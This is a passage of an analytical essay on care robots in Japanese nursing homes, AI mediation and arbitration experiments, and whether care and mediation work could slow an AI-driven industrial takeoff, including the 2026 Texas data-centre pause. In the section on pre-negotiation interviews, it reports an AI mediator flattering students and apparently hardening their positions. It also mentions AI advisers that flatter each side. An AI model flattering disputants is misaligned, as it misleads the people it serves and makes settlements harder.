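Japan has tried care robots more widely and for longer than almost any other country. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) uses 2017 survey data from 857 Japanese nursing homes. About 26% had at least one robot. Monitoring systems, which watch residents in bed, were the most common (14.9% of homes), followed by transfer aids, which help lift residents out of bed (7.7%), mobility aids (5.3%) and communication robots (2.8%).

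Comparing homes with and without robots could mislead, because a home that can't find staff may buy robots for that reason. Eggleston and colleagues therefore used the fact that some prefectures planned to subsidise more robots per nursing home than others, apparently for reasons unrelated to the local supply of workers. If homes in those prefectures had both more robots and more staff, the robots were probably responsible for the extra staff.

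By this method, robots increased the number of care workers by 28% and nurses by 39%. All the growth was in non-regular jobs, which are often part-time and have fewer benefits. Managers of homes with robots were less likely to call staff retention a problem. Stanford University (2026), announcing the study's journal publication that August, said care robots help with labour shortages without necessarily displacing workers.

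The direction of this result is more believable than its size. The simple comparison found only 3% to 8% more staff. Subsidies usually covered half of a robot's price, up to about $1,000, and it is hard to see how a few bed sensors could lead a home to hire a quarter more people. It is also unclear how the homes would have paid the extra staff, since they were nearly full and their revenue did not measurably rise. The survey counted workers rather than hours, which may explain part of the increase, because replacing one full-time carer with two part-time ones would look like growth.

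In an earlier version of the paper, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka also found that robots lowered the monthly wages of regular nurses, which they took as a sign of lighter work. The abstract of the 2026 version no longer includes this finding.

In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston found a much smaller association, using surveys from 2020 and 2022. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they report that doubling the number of monitoring robots was associated with about 3% more caregiving staff, or 1.2 people per home. Robots did a larger share of the tasks they were built for, and carers moved towards tasks that need a human touch. Homes with more robots used fewer restraints and had fewer bedsores, but mobility robots were associated with more falls, perhaps because frail people tried to move about more.

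ITIF's *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024), a think tank's account of the same surveys, reports that robot adoption was associated with reductions of 26% in pressure ulcers, 7% in night-time falls and 3% in full-time care workers. The robots may not have caused these differences, since a well-run home might both buy robots and turn its residents more often, which helps prevent pressure ulcers.

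### Why carers rejected a lifting robot

In an interview with Danely in *Relatives and Robots*, the anthropologist James Wright described the seven months he spent in a Japanese care home that tried three robots: Hug, a lifting robot; Paro, a robot seal; and Pepper, a talking humanoid. The care workers rejected Hug, perhaps more than either of the others, even though over 80% of them had back pain. They wanted to care with their own hands, and one said that the robot moved people "like a piece of luggage".

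The robots also created work. Staff had to clean, store, update and move them, which left less time to talk to residents. Wright blames the view that care is a series of separate steps, which overlooks the relationship that carers build while doing them. But the staff did not dislike technology in general. They used iPads for their notes, and the home later adopted robot vacuum cleaners because nobody wanted to do the vacuuming.

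Nursing-home managers were far more positive about lifting machines. When Eggleston and colleagues surveyed more than 700 of them in 2020, 87.6% agreed that non-wearable transfer robots reduce the physical burden on workers. Both findings could be true, since a machine can reduce strain on workers' backs and still be slow or unpleasant to use. Managers also don't usually do the lifting themselves. Wright studied a single home, so his account can't show how common such failures are. It does suggest that homes with robots might have more staff also partly because the robots need looking after.

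### Humanoids in care homes since 2025

Newer humanoids can do much more than Pepper could, but companies mostly use them for housework. At the Tokyo fair, Ena, from the Japanese start-up Enactic, folded a T-shirt and zipped it into a bag while an employee controlled it remotely. Its arms transmit the forces they encounter to the operator, which many teleoperated robots can't do. ITmedia NEWS reports that Enactic plans to sell it in 2028 for cleaning, laundry and night-time checks, leaving bathing, toileting and transfers to people.

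Other trials are similar. A hospital in Nagoya tested Zeals' D1 robot in August 2026 to guide visitors and clear tables, but Infobae does not report how much human control it needed. Global Times' *How large is China's companion robot market?* describes a wheeled humanoid in Shenzhen that delivers items, folds clothes and tidies tables in residents' rooms, apparently by itself. Other robots there lead tai chi or chat.

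Some companies have announced larger plans. The robot maker Donut Robotics and Charm Care, which runs homes for older people, have been experimenting with humanoids since July 2026. Charm Care is investing ¥300 million in Donut Robotics, according to APOC Wire's press release *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026). People's Daily Online's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) reports that a firm in Wuhan announced it would place 100 humanoids in ordinary households for free, but these too are for housework.

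Massage is an exception. The Straits Times' *'You don't feel so alone'* describes a Beijing centre that has used 43 kinds of robot since it opened in March 2026 and has withdrawn about ten for changes. Three massage robots there use cameras to find the right points on each person's body, and they are fully booked every day. They work under supervision, and one therapist can run three or four at once. These robots do touch older people's bodies, but the customers lie still, can complain, and do not have to be lifted.

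The same centre paid more than 600,000 yuan for a humanoid modelled on a Song Dynasty poet and removed it within days because hardly anyone used it. Visitors most often ask for a robot that gives close physical help. The centre's supplier calls such a robot "the holy grail" and says it has not yet been widely deployed because developers are most cautious about physical assistance.

### Whether care could need fewer people

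One reason to expect faster progress is that engineers can change the room instead of building a robot that imitates a carer. The Korea Times reported that the Seoul showcase included a bed that shifts its occupant's posture to help prevent pressure sores and a sliding transfer system for small homes. A bed that can turn someone over removes the need for a robot that can do it by hand. This is probably the most promising approach to lifting, as it was for factory work. It helps less with washing and dressing, because those tasks still involve handling a person's body, which engineers can't redesign. It could also be slow to reach private homes. Danely points out that relatives still provide most care for older people in Japan.

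People may also welcome machines for tasks that embarrass them. *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (2024) cites research in which people with motor impairments wanted more privacy and time alone. They tended to accept robotic help, especially when designers considered their needs and enough oversight made them feel secure. In Beijing, a 71-year-old woman with chronic pain preferred a massage robot to a human masseur because it pressed so precisely on one spot. Neither case shows that people would rather have a robot than a person wash them or change their nappy. But the complaint about luggage came from a carer, and the resident in the hoist might have felt differently.

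Even machines that never touch anyone could let each carer look after more people. According to ITmedia NEWS, chores such as cleaning and laundry make up about 30% of the work in care facilities. If robots did all of them, the same staff could serve about 1.4 times as many residents. Japan's government expects to need about 2.72 million care workers in 2040, around 570,000 more than it had in 2022. Robots could close that gap by taking over 21% of the work, which is about 70% of the chores, provided they created no new work.

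So far, the nursing-home surveys suggest that robots don't save labour, since homes with robots had more staff. That may be good for residents, who could get more attention. The Beijing massage room and the halved visits to bedrooms are better evidence that one carer can cover more people, though only for a small part of the job.

In trials, machines have monitored people in bed, massaged people who asked for it and fed disabled people who could tell them to stop. No robot in these trials lifted, washed and changed frail residents by itself, let alone residents who might resist. A convincing trial of such care would run for months in an ordinary nursing home and count injuries, refusals and the times a carer had to step in.

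## Whether AI can mediate disputes

Mediation should be easier for AI than physical care, the other test case, because most of a mediator's work is talking, which language models already do well. People might still do the work because machines do it badly, because disputants want a person, or because the rules require one. Almost all the experiments so far test only the first of these reasons.

### What a mediator does

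Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026), in *MedAIting with the Mediators*, interviewed 21 professional mediators about how they work. Before anyone discusses the dispute, the mediator has to reach both sides, persuade them to take part, arrange a time and explain what will happen. All 21 agreed that whether a case is suitable for mediation depends mainly on whether the parties are willing.

Each side then explains its grievance, either in the same room or separately. Thirteen of the mediators described private meetings called caucuses, where people can admit things they would not say in front of someone they distrust.

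A mediator listens for the interest behind each demand, meaning the reason a person makes it. In a textbook example, two people fight over an orange, but she wants only the pulp and he wants only the rind, so both can get more than they would by cutting it in half. Interests can be harder to guess. One mediator imagined a person who argues about the temperature of a room but is really upset about an uncle who died of pneumonia. A neighbour who wants a fence moved forty centimetres may mostly want an apology for a felled tree.

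Once there are offers, the mediator tests them, often in private, with questions such as "Could you actually pay this?" If the terms survive, she drafts an agreement that sets out who will do what and when. She also has to keep both sides committed, though she cannot make them stay. One mediator described the aim as "the thermostat, not the thermometer", meaning that she sets the mood of the room instead of reacting to it.

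### How mediation differs from arbitration, judgment and common ground

| Process | Who decides | What binds the parties |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | The disputants | The agreement they sign |
| Arbitration | An arbitrator whom both sides agreed to use | The arbitrator's award |
| Court judgment | A judge, even if one side never wanted a trial | The power of the state |
| Finding a common statement | The members of a group, by rating or ranking drafts | Nothing |

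We can't infer much about how well AI would handle one of these processes from how well it handles another. For example, an AI that drafts sound arbitration awards from documents may still be unable to keep a neighbour from walking out of mediation.

The settlement rate, the share of disputes that end in agreement, is an incomplete measure of a mediator's success because a mediator can raise it by wearing people down. A fuller test would also measure whether both sides still keep the agreement a year later, whether the weaker side gave up too much, and how satisfied each side is. Some mediators care more about the relationship than about agreement. One told Garcia Ayala and colleagues that success means two people can go back to being pleasant, or at least neutral, with each other. Most AI experiments measure only the settlement rate or none of these outcomes.

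### The Habermas Machine

The best-known experiments on AI mediation are about finding a common statement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups in the United Kingdom, usually of five people, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Participants didn't talk to one another directly. Each privately wrote a short opinion, and the system turned the opinions into a statement for the whole group.

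One language model wrote many candidate statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, based on what that member had written. The system then used the predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election, with a counting rule that stops near-identical statements from splitting the vote. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that this election contributed more to the system's success than any other part.

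The members ranked the best candidate statements themselves, wrote criticisms of the winner, and then ranked a set of revised statements. They preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time.

To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators were trained and could earn a generous bonus for writing the statement their group preferred, but they were not professionals. The groups preferred the AI's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The AI's statements were longer, at about 126 words compared with 105, but members still rated their agreement with them higher after the researchers controlled for length. This comparison left out the round of criticism.

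The process also brought opinions closer together. In one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement did not rise in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. The procedure, rather than the AI, may explain much of the convergence, because opinions also converged in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement.

Agreeing on a statement is much easier than settling a dispute, because nobody has to give anything up. Two divorcing parents could both endorse a statement that children need a stable home and time with each parent, and still fight over who has them on school nights. Tessler and colleagues note that people may endorse a statement because it fairly describes a disagreement that remains. They treat common ground as shared information that people can use in later proposals. The voting method doesn't carry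 over to settling disputes either. Four people in a group of five can outvote the fifth, but two neighbours who disagree have no majority, and either can refuse to sign.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites the objection that a system built to maximise agreement may work against real deliberation. Similarly, an AI mediator may hide a disagreement by proposing smooth wording that both sides accept because each reads it differently.

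### Choosing what to say in a dispute

Early work on disputes gave AI a supporting role. *LLMediator* (2023) used GPT-4 to make angry messages less inflammatory and to draft a mediator's replies. Later researchers compared such replies with human-written ones.

Tan, Westermann and colleagues (2024), in *Robots in the Middle*, invented 50 short disputes, including one between neighbours about noisy dogs. People and GPT-4o each chose from a Canadian government list of 13 things a mediator can do, such as suggesting a break or turning the conversation from the past to the future. Both also wrote messages to the disputants. Evaluators who did not know which responses were GPT-4o's rated its choices at least as good as the people's in 62% of cases, and its messages in 84%.

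The first figure is less impressive than it sounds because it includes ties. The evaluators preferred GPT-4o's choice in 22 cases and the person's in 19. The people were also a weak comparison, because they were the researchers, who had no training in mediation and were not native English speakers. In a dispute about an embarrassing photo, one of them told the photo's owner that he must delete it because keeping it was illegal. Mediators are not supposed to issue rulings, and a professional would probably have avoided that mistake.

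A mediator has to decide when to step in as well as what to say. In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 read 1,782 role-played arguments between a buyer and a seller. After each exchange, without knowing how the argument would end, it rated the need for a mediator from 1 to 10. Its ratings averaged 5.5 for arguments that ended in deadlock and 3.2 for those that ended in a deal. The researchers also asked 106 people to compare an AI intervention with one by an untrained person, and 71 preferred the AI's. But these people were onlookers, so they could only guess how the buyer or seller would have responded to either message.

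### Trials with live disputants

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) came closer to a real test. The researchers paid 164 people to play an online seller whose customer complains of receiving the wrong basketball jersey. The customer wants a refund, and each side has posted a bad review of the other. GPT-4o always played the customer.

Sellers divided 100 points among the issues to show how much each mattered to them. They could earn a bonus of up to $3 for a good deal, but no bonus if either side walked away. The points show why a mediator might help.

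| Issue | Points for the buyer | Average points for the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | 57 for getting it | 38.9 for refusing it |
| Buyer's review | 14 for keeping it up | 30.3 for getting it removed |
| Seller's review | 16 for getting it removed | 15.7 for keeping it up |
| Apology from the other side | 13 | 15.1 |

Suppose a buyer and seller split the refund, leave both reviews up and do not apologise. The buyer scores 42.5 points and an average seller about 35. If the seller instead pays the full refund, the buyer removes the bad review and both apologise, the buyer scores 70 and the seller about 61. Both do better because the buyer cares more about the money than about the review.

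An AI mediated some disputes, using GPT-5 to write its messages and a smaller model to decide when to step in. An untrained person mediated others, and the rest had no mediator.

| Mediator | Disputes | Share that ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47% |
| None | 59 | 54% |
| Untrained person | 50 | 58% |

These differences could easily be due to chance. Based on the counts, the AI's true effect could plausibly range from 25 percentage points fewer deadlocks than with no mediator to 11 points more. A trial would need about 800 disputes in each group to have a good chance of detecting a real difference of seven points.

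The evidence that the AI behaved differently from the human mediators is stronger. The AI proposed trades at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. When the two sides' priorities left more room for trades, sellers scored more points with the AI mediator than with a person. Sellers' messages also became less negative after the AI intervened, but not measurably after a person did. However, another language model rated the emotions in those messages, and its ratings matched people's moderately well for anger and not at all for fear.

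The experiment made mediation easier by showing both kinds of mediator each side's points, which real disputants rarely reveal so neatly. But the AI buyer probably made it harder by being more stubborn than most people. More than half of the disputes ended in deadlock, compared with only about one in five in an earlier version where people played both roles. The researchers told sellers only afterwards which of the others were AI, so the trial can't show whether people would accept a mediator they knew was AI.

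*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) compared an AI with professional mediators, but only in the private conversation before a negotiation. Each of 38 students played a roommate in a quarrel over chores, noise and guests, and talked for eight to ten minutes with either the AI or a professional. Trust in the mediator rose by about two-thirds of a point on a five-point scale in both groups, and the AI guessed the students' preferences more accurately than the professionals did. With only about 20 students in each group, the study could have missed a fairly large difference between the groups.

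The AI also flattered people, with affirmation in about 37% of its messages, compared with 19% of the professionals'. Students who talked to the AI then rated the disputed issues slightly more important (by 0.20 points), while those who talked to a professional rated them less important (by 0.36 points). This suggests the AI may have hardened their positions, the opposite of what a mediator wants. Bergen and Kraus later changed the AI's instructions and reduced the share of affirming messages to 17%. The students were preparing to negotiate with fictional roommates, so the ratings can't show whether either kind of preparation leads to better agreements.

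### Bids, odds and settlement figures

Online dispute resolution lets people settle disputes over small claims and failed purchases through a website. Much of it uses simple tools such as shared documents, video calls and fixed rules for exchanging offers. In blind bidding, for example, each side enters an amount that the other can't see, and the software announces a deal if the amounts meet. Chan, a lawyer who runs an arbitration centre in Hong Kong, recounts in *AI mediator* how bidding software called Smartsettle ONE settled a three-month-old British dispute over £2,000 in less than an hour in 2019. Chan points out that the two sides had only a single sum of money left to settle.

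Language models can help find a sum to settle a dispute. *AI can now resolve commercial disputes. Is the world ready?*, a practitioner's article from Wolters Kluwer, describes a series of prompts that lead an AI from a summary of the case to the possible outcomes of a trial, their probabilities and a suggested settlement.

Some standard arithmetic shows when this should help. Let *D* be the amount at stake and *C* the two sides' legal costs added together, with each side paying its own. The claimant puts the chance of winning at *p*, while the other side puts the claimant's chance at *q*. The claimant should accept anything above *pD* minus her own costs, and the other side should pay anything up to *qD* plus his. A payment that suits both exists whenever

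*C* > (*p* − *q*)*D*.

If moving the fence is worth $6,000 and a trial would cost the neighbours $10,000 between them, some settlement would leave both better off than they expect to be after a trial, even if each is certain of winning. A more accurate forecast won't help much, because money isn't what prevents a deal. But if the strip of land is worth $100,000, a gap of more than ten percentage points between their estimates of the odds is enough to prevent a deal, and a realistic forecast could help a lot.

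Lawyers report that clients' own use of AI often has the opposite effect. According to Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, it gives clients unrealistic expectations and leads them to second-guess their lawyers. An AI adviser that flatters each side separately would widen the gap between *p* and *q*.

Program on Negotiation's *AI Mediation* describes a subtler use of AI in a real dispute. A landlord wanted $550,000 over a broken lease, and the other side would not go above $120,000. The mediator, Myer Sankary, asked ChatGPT for a figure, and it suggested $275,000. He kept the figure secret but got both sides to agree to accept it if their talks failed. They then resumed bargaining and settled at $270,000. Neither side knew ChatGPT's figure when they settled, so they were probably moved by the prospect of having to accept an unknown amount. Sankary, not ChatGPT,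 designed that procedure and persuaded both sides to trust it. The fallback was also closer to arbitration than to mediation, since it would have bound them to a figure they had not chosen.

### The AI arbitrator

Arbitration suits current AI better than mediation, because an arbitrator can decide some cases from documents alone. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international division announced that their AI arbitrator was available for two-party construction disputes without live testimony (AAA-ICDR, 2025).

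Both sides must agree to use the American Arbitration Association's (AAA) AI arbitrator. The AI summarises their claims and evidence, and they can correct the summary. It then analyses the law and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the final decision. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) reports that the AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards. Early testing by the AAA suggested that the system cuts costs by 35% to 45% and time by 20% to 25%.

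The time saving may be modest because much of the process is spent waiting for people, and faster drafting does not shorten those waits. According to Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?*, the other side has ten business days to respond to a claim, and three rounds of written submissions then follow at ten-day intervals.

It is less clear how much work the human arbitrator does. According to Mondaq, the AAA has given no firm guidance on how deeply arbitrators must examine the submissions. The AI saves them little time if they reread everything, but if they only skim a persuasive draft, the AI has largely made the decision, even though a human signs it. The savings also can't show whether the awards are as accurate or fair as before.

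Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) reports that the AAA considers the tool "not suitable" for live witnesses or complex facts. The AAA has planned to extend the tool to other kinds of dispute, and has developed a simulator that gives one party a non-binding prediction of the result, which could help a mediator test an offer. For mediation, the American Arbitration Association (2026) has introduced a tool that drafts the agreement to mediate and leaves the sessions to people. It also reported that requests for consumer mediation rose by 79% in 2025, so cheap AI has not yet removed the demand for its mediators.

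### Trust, bias and private lies

Mediation needs the consent of both sides, so distrust of AI is a bigger obstacle than in most services. If 30% of people would refuse an AI mediator, and disputants' attitudes are unrelated, both sides would accept one in only 49% of disputes. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a political discussion if AI ran it, especially those already sceptical of AI. However, they had not seen what the AI could do, and the students in Bergen and Kraus's experiment came to trust their AI within ten minutes.

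Some disputants may prefer a machine because, like the participants in Shi and colleagues' experiments, they expect it to judge them less. A machine also has no family ties to either side. But an AI mediator can look neutral without being so. An online marketplace that supplies the mediator for disputes between its sellers and customers may prefer quick settlements to fair ones, or favour the sellers who bring it the most business. Garcia Ayala and colleagues call this a "prioritization challenge", because the parties, the host institution and the paying client may all want different things from the AI.

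Human mediation can also be unfair. *An experiment on algorithmic mediation*, the registration of a trial due to run until March 2027, cites growing evidence that informal mediation can disadvantage people with less power. Stricter rules might protect them, though a language model can carry prejudices from the text it learned from. Its operators could at least check for this by running the same dispute many times and swapping the parties' names, sexes or accents. This test wouldn't work on a human mediator, who would remember the first attempt.

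Private sessions raise other difficulties. A disputant can lie to any mediator about the least he will accept, but with a widely available model he could also rehearse at home, trying different stories until he finds the one that produces the best proposal. The mediator must also protect confidences. Suppose the fence's owner says in confidence that he would pay $2,000 to leave it where it is, and the neighbour then asks the mediator whether the owner is willing to compromise. A truthful answer may reveal the secret, a false one would be manipulation, and a refusal to answer may hint at the truth. Experienced mediators use their judgement in such moments, but none of the experiments above tested whether an AI can do so when both sides have a lot to lose.

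The strongest reply to these worries is that many people get no mediator, or a hurried one. Bergen and Kraus cite a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34% skipped substantive preparation with the parties in civil cases and 61% in family cases. An AI could talk to each parent in a family case for hours, even at midnight, without losing patience. When a professional's fee would exceed the sum at stake, as in a quarrel over a parcel, the fair comparison is between AI mediation and no mediation. Hale and Gratch compared the two and could not show that the AI led to more settlements.

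### The fence

The boundary dispute combines tasks that a current model could do with others that it could not do alone.

| Step | What a model could do now | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing both neighbours in | Explain the process and arrange times | A reason for an unwilling neighbour to reply |
| Hearing each in confidence | Listen, ask questions and summarise | A reliable legal promise of secrecy |
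| Establishing the facts | Compare deeds, plans and a survey report | Someone to measure the ground |
| Separating demands from interests | Ask about the tree and the remark at the party | Signs that people give without words |
| Testing offers | Estimate the cost and likely result of a trial | Honest answers from both sides |
| Drafting terms | Write clear duties and dates | Signatures and perhaps registration |
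| Keeping both committed | Send reminders and reopen talks | Anyone whose disapproval they fear |

Some of the missing items matter more than others. The AI's lack of a body is only a small obstacle to measuring the line, since a surveyor can do that in a morning. It is a bigger obstacle if the neighbours need to meet. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that private, written mediation may miss gestures and the chance to build a relationship. That relationship matters here because the neighbours will go on living next to each other.

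Confidentiality depends on law as well as software. Many legal systems limit how courts can use what people say during mediation, but rules written for human mediators may not clearly protect a conversation with a chatbot. The company that runs the chatbot may also keep a record. If the fence's owner fears that his admission could reach a judge, he will not make it, and the model will have less information to use in mediating.

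An AI mediator can't enforce a settlement, but neither can a human one, and a signed settlement is usually a contract whoever drafted it. A contract can't make neighbours friendly, though, and one about land may not bind the next owner unless they register it, so they may need a lawyer.

A mediator's standing in the community is the hardest thing for an AI to supply. The owner may plant the promised tree partly because he would be embarrassed to face the mediator otherwise. But a mediator from a court scheme who is a stranger to the parties also lacks that influence, and still settles some disputes.

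An AI could conduct the private interviews and write the draft, while a person both neighbours respect runs the meeting at the fence. Sixteen of the 21 mediators Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed were interested in AI that could support a session without taking it over. However, the researchers warn that mediators would have to supervise the AI, explain it to the parties and sometimes overrule it, which could use up much of the time the AI saved.

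## Whether care and mediation would hold back a takeoff

Machines may be slow to take over physical care and mediation. How much this matters depends on the kind of takeoff. One test is to suppose that machines never learn to do a task and ask whether the feedback loop would stop, slow down or continue. For example, if machines never learned to write code, a software intelligence explosion could not start, because human programmers would still limit the pace of research.

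| Route | If machines never give physical care | If machines never mediate |
|---|---|---|
| Software intelligence explosion | Continues | Continues |
| Industrial explosion | Continues, but could slow while it still needs human workers | Continues, but could slow where people can block building |
| Growth in everything people buy | Speeds up, then slows as care becomes scarce | Speeds up, then slows a little |

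The software loop does not require care work or mediation. Two research teams may disagree about who gets the chips, but a manager can decide.

Binder's point about babysitters applies to most of the industrial route. It is harder to say whether care and mediation would hold back a takeoff if the factories still need some workers, or if neighbors object to the factories.

Broad economic growth is different because care is part of what has to grow. Mediation is too, but people spend much less on it and can often do without it by going to court or living with the dispute.

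### The freed-worker argument

Binder argues that the last few tasks, whatever they are, need not hold back a takeoff. If people must still do one task in 20, the workers released from the other 19 can do it, so production can grow twentyfold before it needs more workers. He expects that engineers will probably have automated the last task by then.

The task model that economists use for weak links offers a way to check this. Suppose an economy has 20 equally important tasks, each with a twentieth of the workers, and machines then supply unlimited amounts of 19 of them. Output now depends only on the labour in the last task. If that labour increases *m* times, output rises

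*m* × 20^(σ/(1 − σ))

times. If every freed worker moves to the last task, *m* is 20. If none can, *m* is 1. If a tenth of them can, *m* is 2.9.

| σ | No freed workers move | A tenth move | All move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | No gain | 2.9 times | 20 times |
| 0.3 | 3.6 times | 10 times | 72 times |
| 0.5 | 20 times | 58 times | 400 times |

Binder's arithmetic is right, and even cautious, because output rises twentyfold when no task can substitute for another and much further when tasks can partly substitute. But the argument depends heavily on people moving to other work, since output is 20 times higher if everyone moves than if nobody does, whatever σ is.

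The larger numbers are hard to take literally when the last task is care. A nursing home with 20 times as many carers could give each resident 20 baths a day, but nobody wants that many. Still, with a ceiling this high, people would live through something very like an explosion long before a shortage of carers ended it. An economy that grew by 30% a year would take more than eleven years to become 20 times larger, and about 23 years to become 400 times larger.

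### What the calculation leaves out

The model automates 19 tasks overnight, and it counts only tasks that people do now. Jones and Tonetti also count tasks that machines already do, and they estimate that people did only 19% of all tasks in 2023. Cutting that share to 5% would put 3.8 times as many workers on each remaining task, not 20 times as many, and would take about 78 years at the past rate of automation. Binder's argument is about what happens once AI can do nearly everything, so it isn't a reason to expect that soon.

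His argument also requires machines to take over the last task before growth uses up the freed workers. His figures for energy output imply that twentyfold growth would take roughly nine or ten years, allowing for a slow start. That may be long enough to design a robot that can fit awkward cables, but it may not be long enough to change a law that reserves a job for people or a dying patient's preference for a human nurse.

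Retraining takes time too, though AI could shorten it by directing workers through cameras and earpieces. Cotra and Lee discussed a whole society run this way, which Lee thought could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything at a reasonable cost, though he hoped people would refuse to live like that. An earpiece could guide a novice through replacing a pump, but it would be less useful to a new carer looking after a frightened woman who has never met them and trusts only her usual carer.

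Displaced workers may also live too far from where they are needed. A paralegal in Leeds who loses his job to AI can't help at Lee's Chilean mine unless he moves there, and he may be unable to move because his mother in Leeds needs him.

### How many workers care would keep

Japan gives a rough idea of how many people work in care. Government figures imply that it had about 2.15 million care workers in 2022, about 3% of the roughly 67 million people in work. The government expects the country to need 2.72 million in 2040, which would be about 4% of the same workforce, or more if the workforce shrinks. These totals leave out nursery staff and relatives who provide unpaid care.

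Paid carers already work outside the factories, so keeping them in care would not reduce Binder's twentyfold rise. Care would reduce it only by employing more people, and that increase could be large. Binder lists round-the-clock personal care among the things people might want once production is cheap. If humans provide it, each client needs 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 carers working 40 hours each. If 5% of the population had such care, the carers would make up 21% of the population, or 42% of all workers in a country where half the population works.

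Even then, if people still had to do one task in 20, the remaining workers could support about twelve times today's production instead of twenty. The need for care depends on how many people there are, while the need for cable fitters depends on how much industry builds. Care is therefore unlikely to hold back an industrial explosion just by using up workers.

### Looking after the people who are still needed

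Care could still matter because industry would need some human workers, perhaps tens of millions in Lee's view. They would get ill, and their children and ageing parents would need care. Cotra's self-sufficient AI would need no such workers, but there could be many years of growth before anything like it exists.

Childcare shows how the freed-worker argument can fail. Suppose a nursery worker looks after five children whose parents all have jobs. If she leaves to assemble robots and nobody replaces her, industry gains one worker, but up to five parents may have to stop working to look after their children. The same can happen when a care home closes and the residents' sons and daughters have to care for them.

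The risk is greatest at the start, in the investment boom that Binder expects. Nurseries and care homes would then have to match the wages of factories and building sites, or lose staff just when industry most needs people. But a booming economy could afford to pay carers more, so governments could solve this problem with money even if robots never learn to do care work. The problem could slow a badly managed boom but would probably not stop one.

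### Conflict over building

Conflict over building, by contrast, grows with the amount of building. If an economy doubles its mines, power lines and data centres every year, it needs twice as many new sites each year as the year before, and most sites have neighbours who may object.

Such conflict can quickly hold up construction, as it did in Texas in 2026. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre trying to connect to the main Texas grid, and said that none could move forward until it was complete. According to *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026), requests for connection totalled about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record peak demand, and data centres accounted for about 90% of that total. The audit was to cover tax breaks, electricity, water, ownership, noise, lighting and distance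 from neighbours.

The grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), confirmed in its *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026) that it had stopped approving data centres that use 75 megawatts or more to switch on. It also paused a study of which large projects the grid could serve. The law firm Gibson Dunn told clients in *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) that the order was "not a moratorium on data center development", and that the study's results were still due in April 2027.

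Jones and Tonetti point out that when every task is essential, adding a new one can easily reduce output. The audit was such a task, because no amount of cheap steel or good software could make up for a missing approval.

Developers did have ways around the first order. The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) noted that it might not apply in about 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region, or to sites that generate all their own power. In September, Abbott limited the on-site power option by telling the state's environmental regulator to stop approving permits for data centres, as DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* reported. Companies needed those permits to build new gas plants on their sites.

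### How the Texas pause turned out

Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a longer pause. About ten days later, his office told the environmental regulator that ERCOT had finished gathering information about effects on communities, and the regulator resumed processing permits. According to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, a reprint of a Texas Tribune article, the campaign group Public Citizen complained that communities had not seen the results.

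Developers won approval for 2.9 gigawatts of on-site gas plants within days, according to Thomas (2026) in *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*. One approval went to SpaceX, for a project that Fox 7 Austin values at $24 billion in *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

The grid audit took longer. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported on 3 December that ERCOT planned to finish it by 10 December and present the findings a week later. After four months, the audit required before new grid approvals was still incomplete, while companies with their own gas plants could already go ahead.

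More delay is likely. Hinojosa takes office on 19 January and plans to freeze all data centre approvals until the legislature passes rules on water, electricity and tax breaks, according to Infobae's *Texas mantendrá congelados los nuevos centros de datos* (2026). Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits* reports that she doubts she can stop projects that already have approval. It also describes a state senate bill whose rules would take effect in September 2027, almost 13 months after Abbott's first order. Output in Binder's automated economy would roughly double over those 13 months.

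### What delays do to growth

A single pause does limited damage. If an economy that doubles every year stops growing for four months, it will be about 21% smaller at every later date than it would have been without the pause, but it will still double every year after that.

A permanent wait for approval is worse. Let *g*₀ be the growth rate if new equipment starts work at once, and let *T* be the number of years that it stands idle first. The equipment that starts work today was paid for *T* years ago, when the economy was smaller, so the growth rate *g* satisfies

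*g* = *g*₀e^(−*gT*).

If the economy would double every year with no wait, a two-year wait makes each doubling take two years. The slowdown is this large when finished buildings stand idle, which can happen if there is a pause on switching them on. Waiting for permission to start building slows growth less, because the developer has not yet spent most of the money. Developers can also apply years in advance if they know the rules.

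Delays of this length would slow an industrial explosion without preventing it. A refusal could do more, but only if nobody else says yes.

### Whether building would move elsewhere

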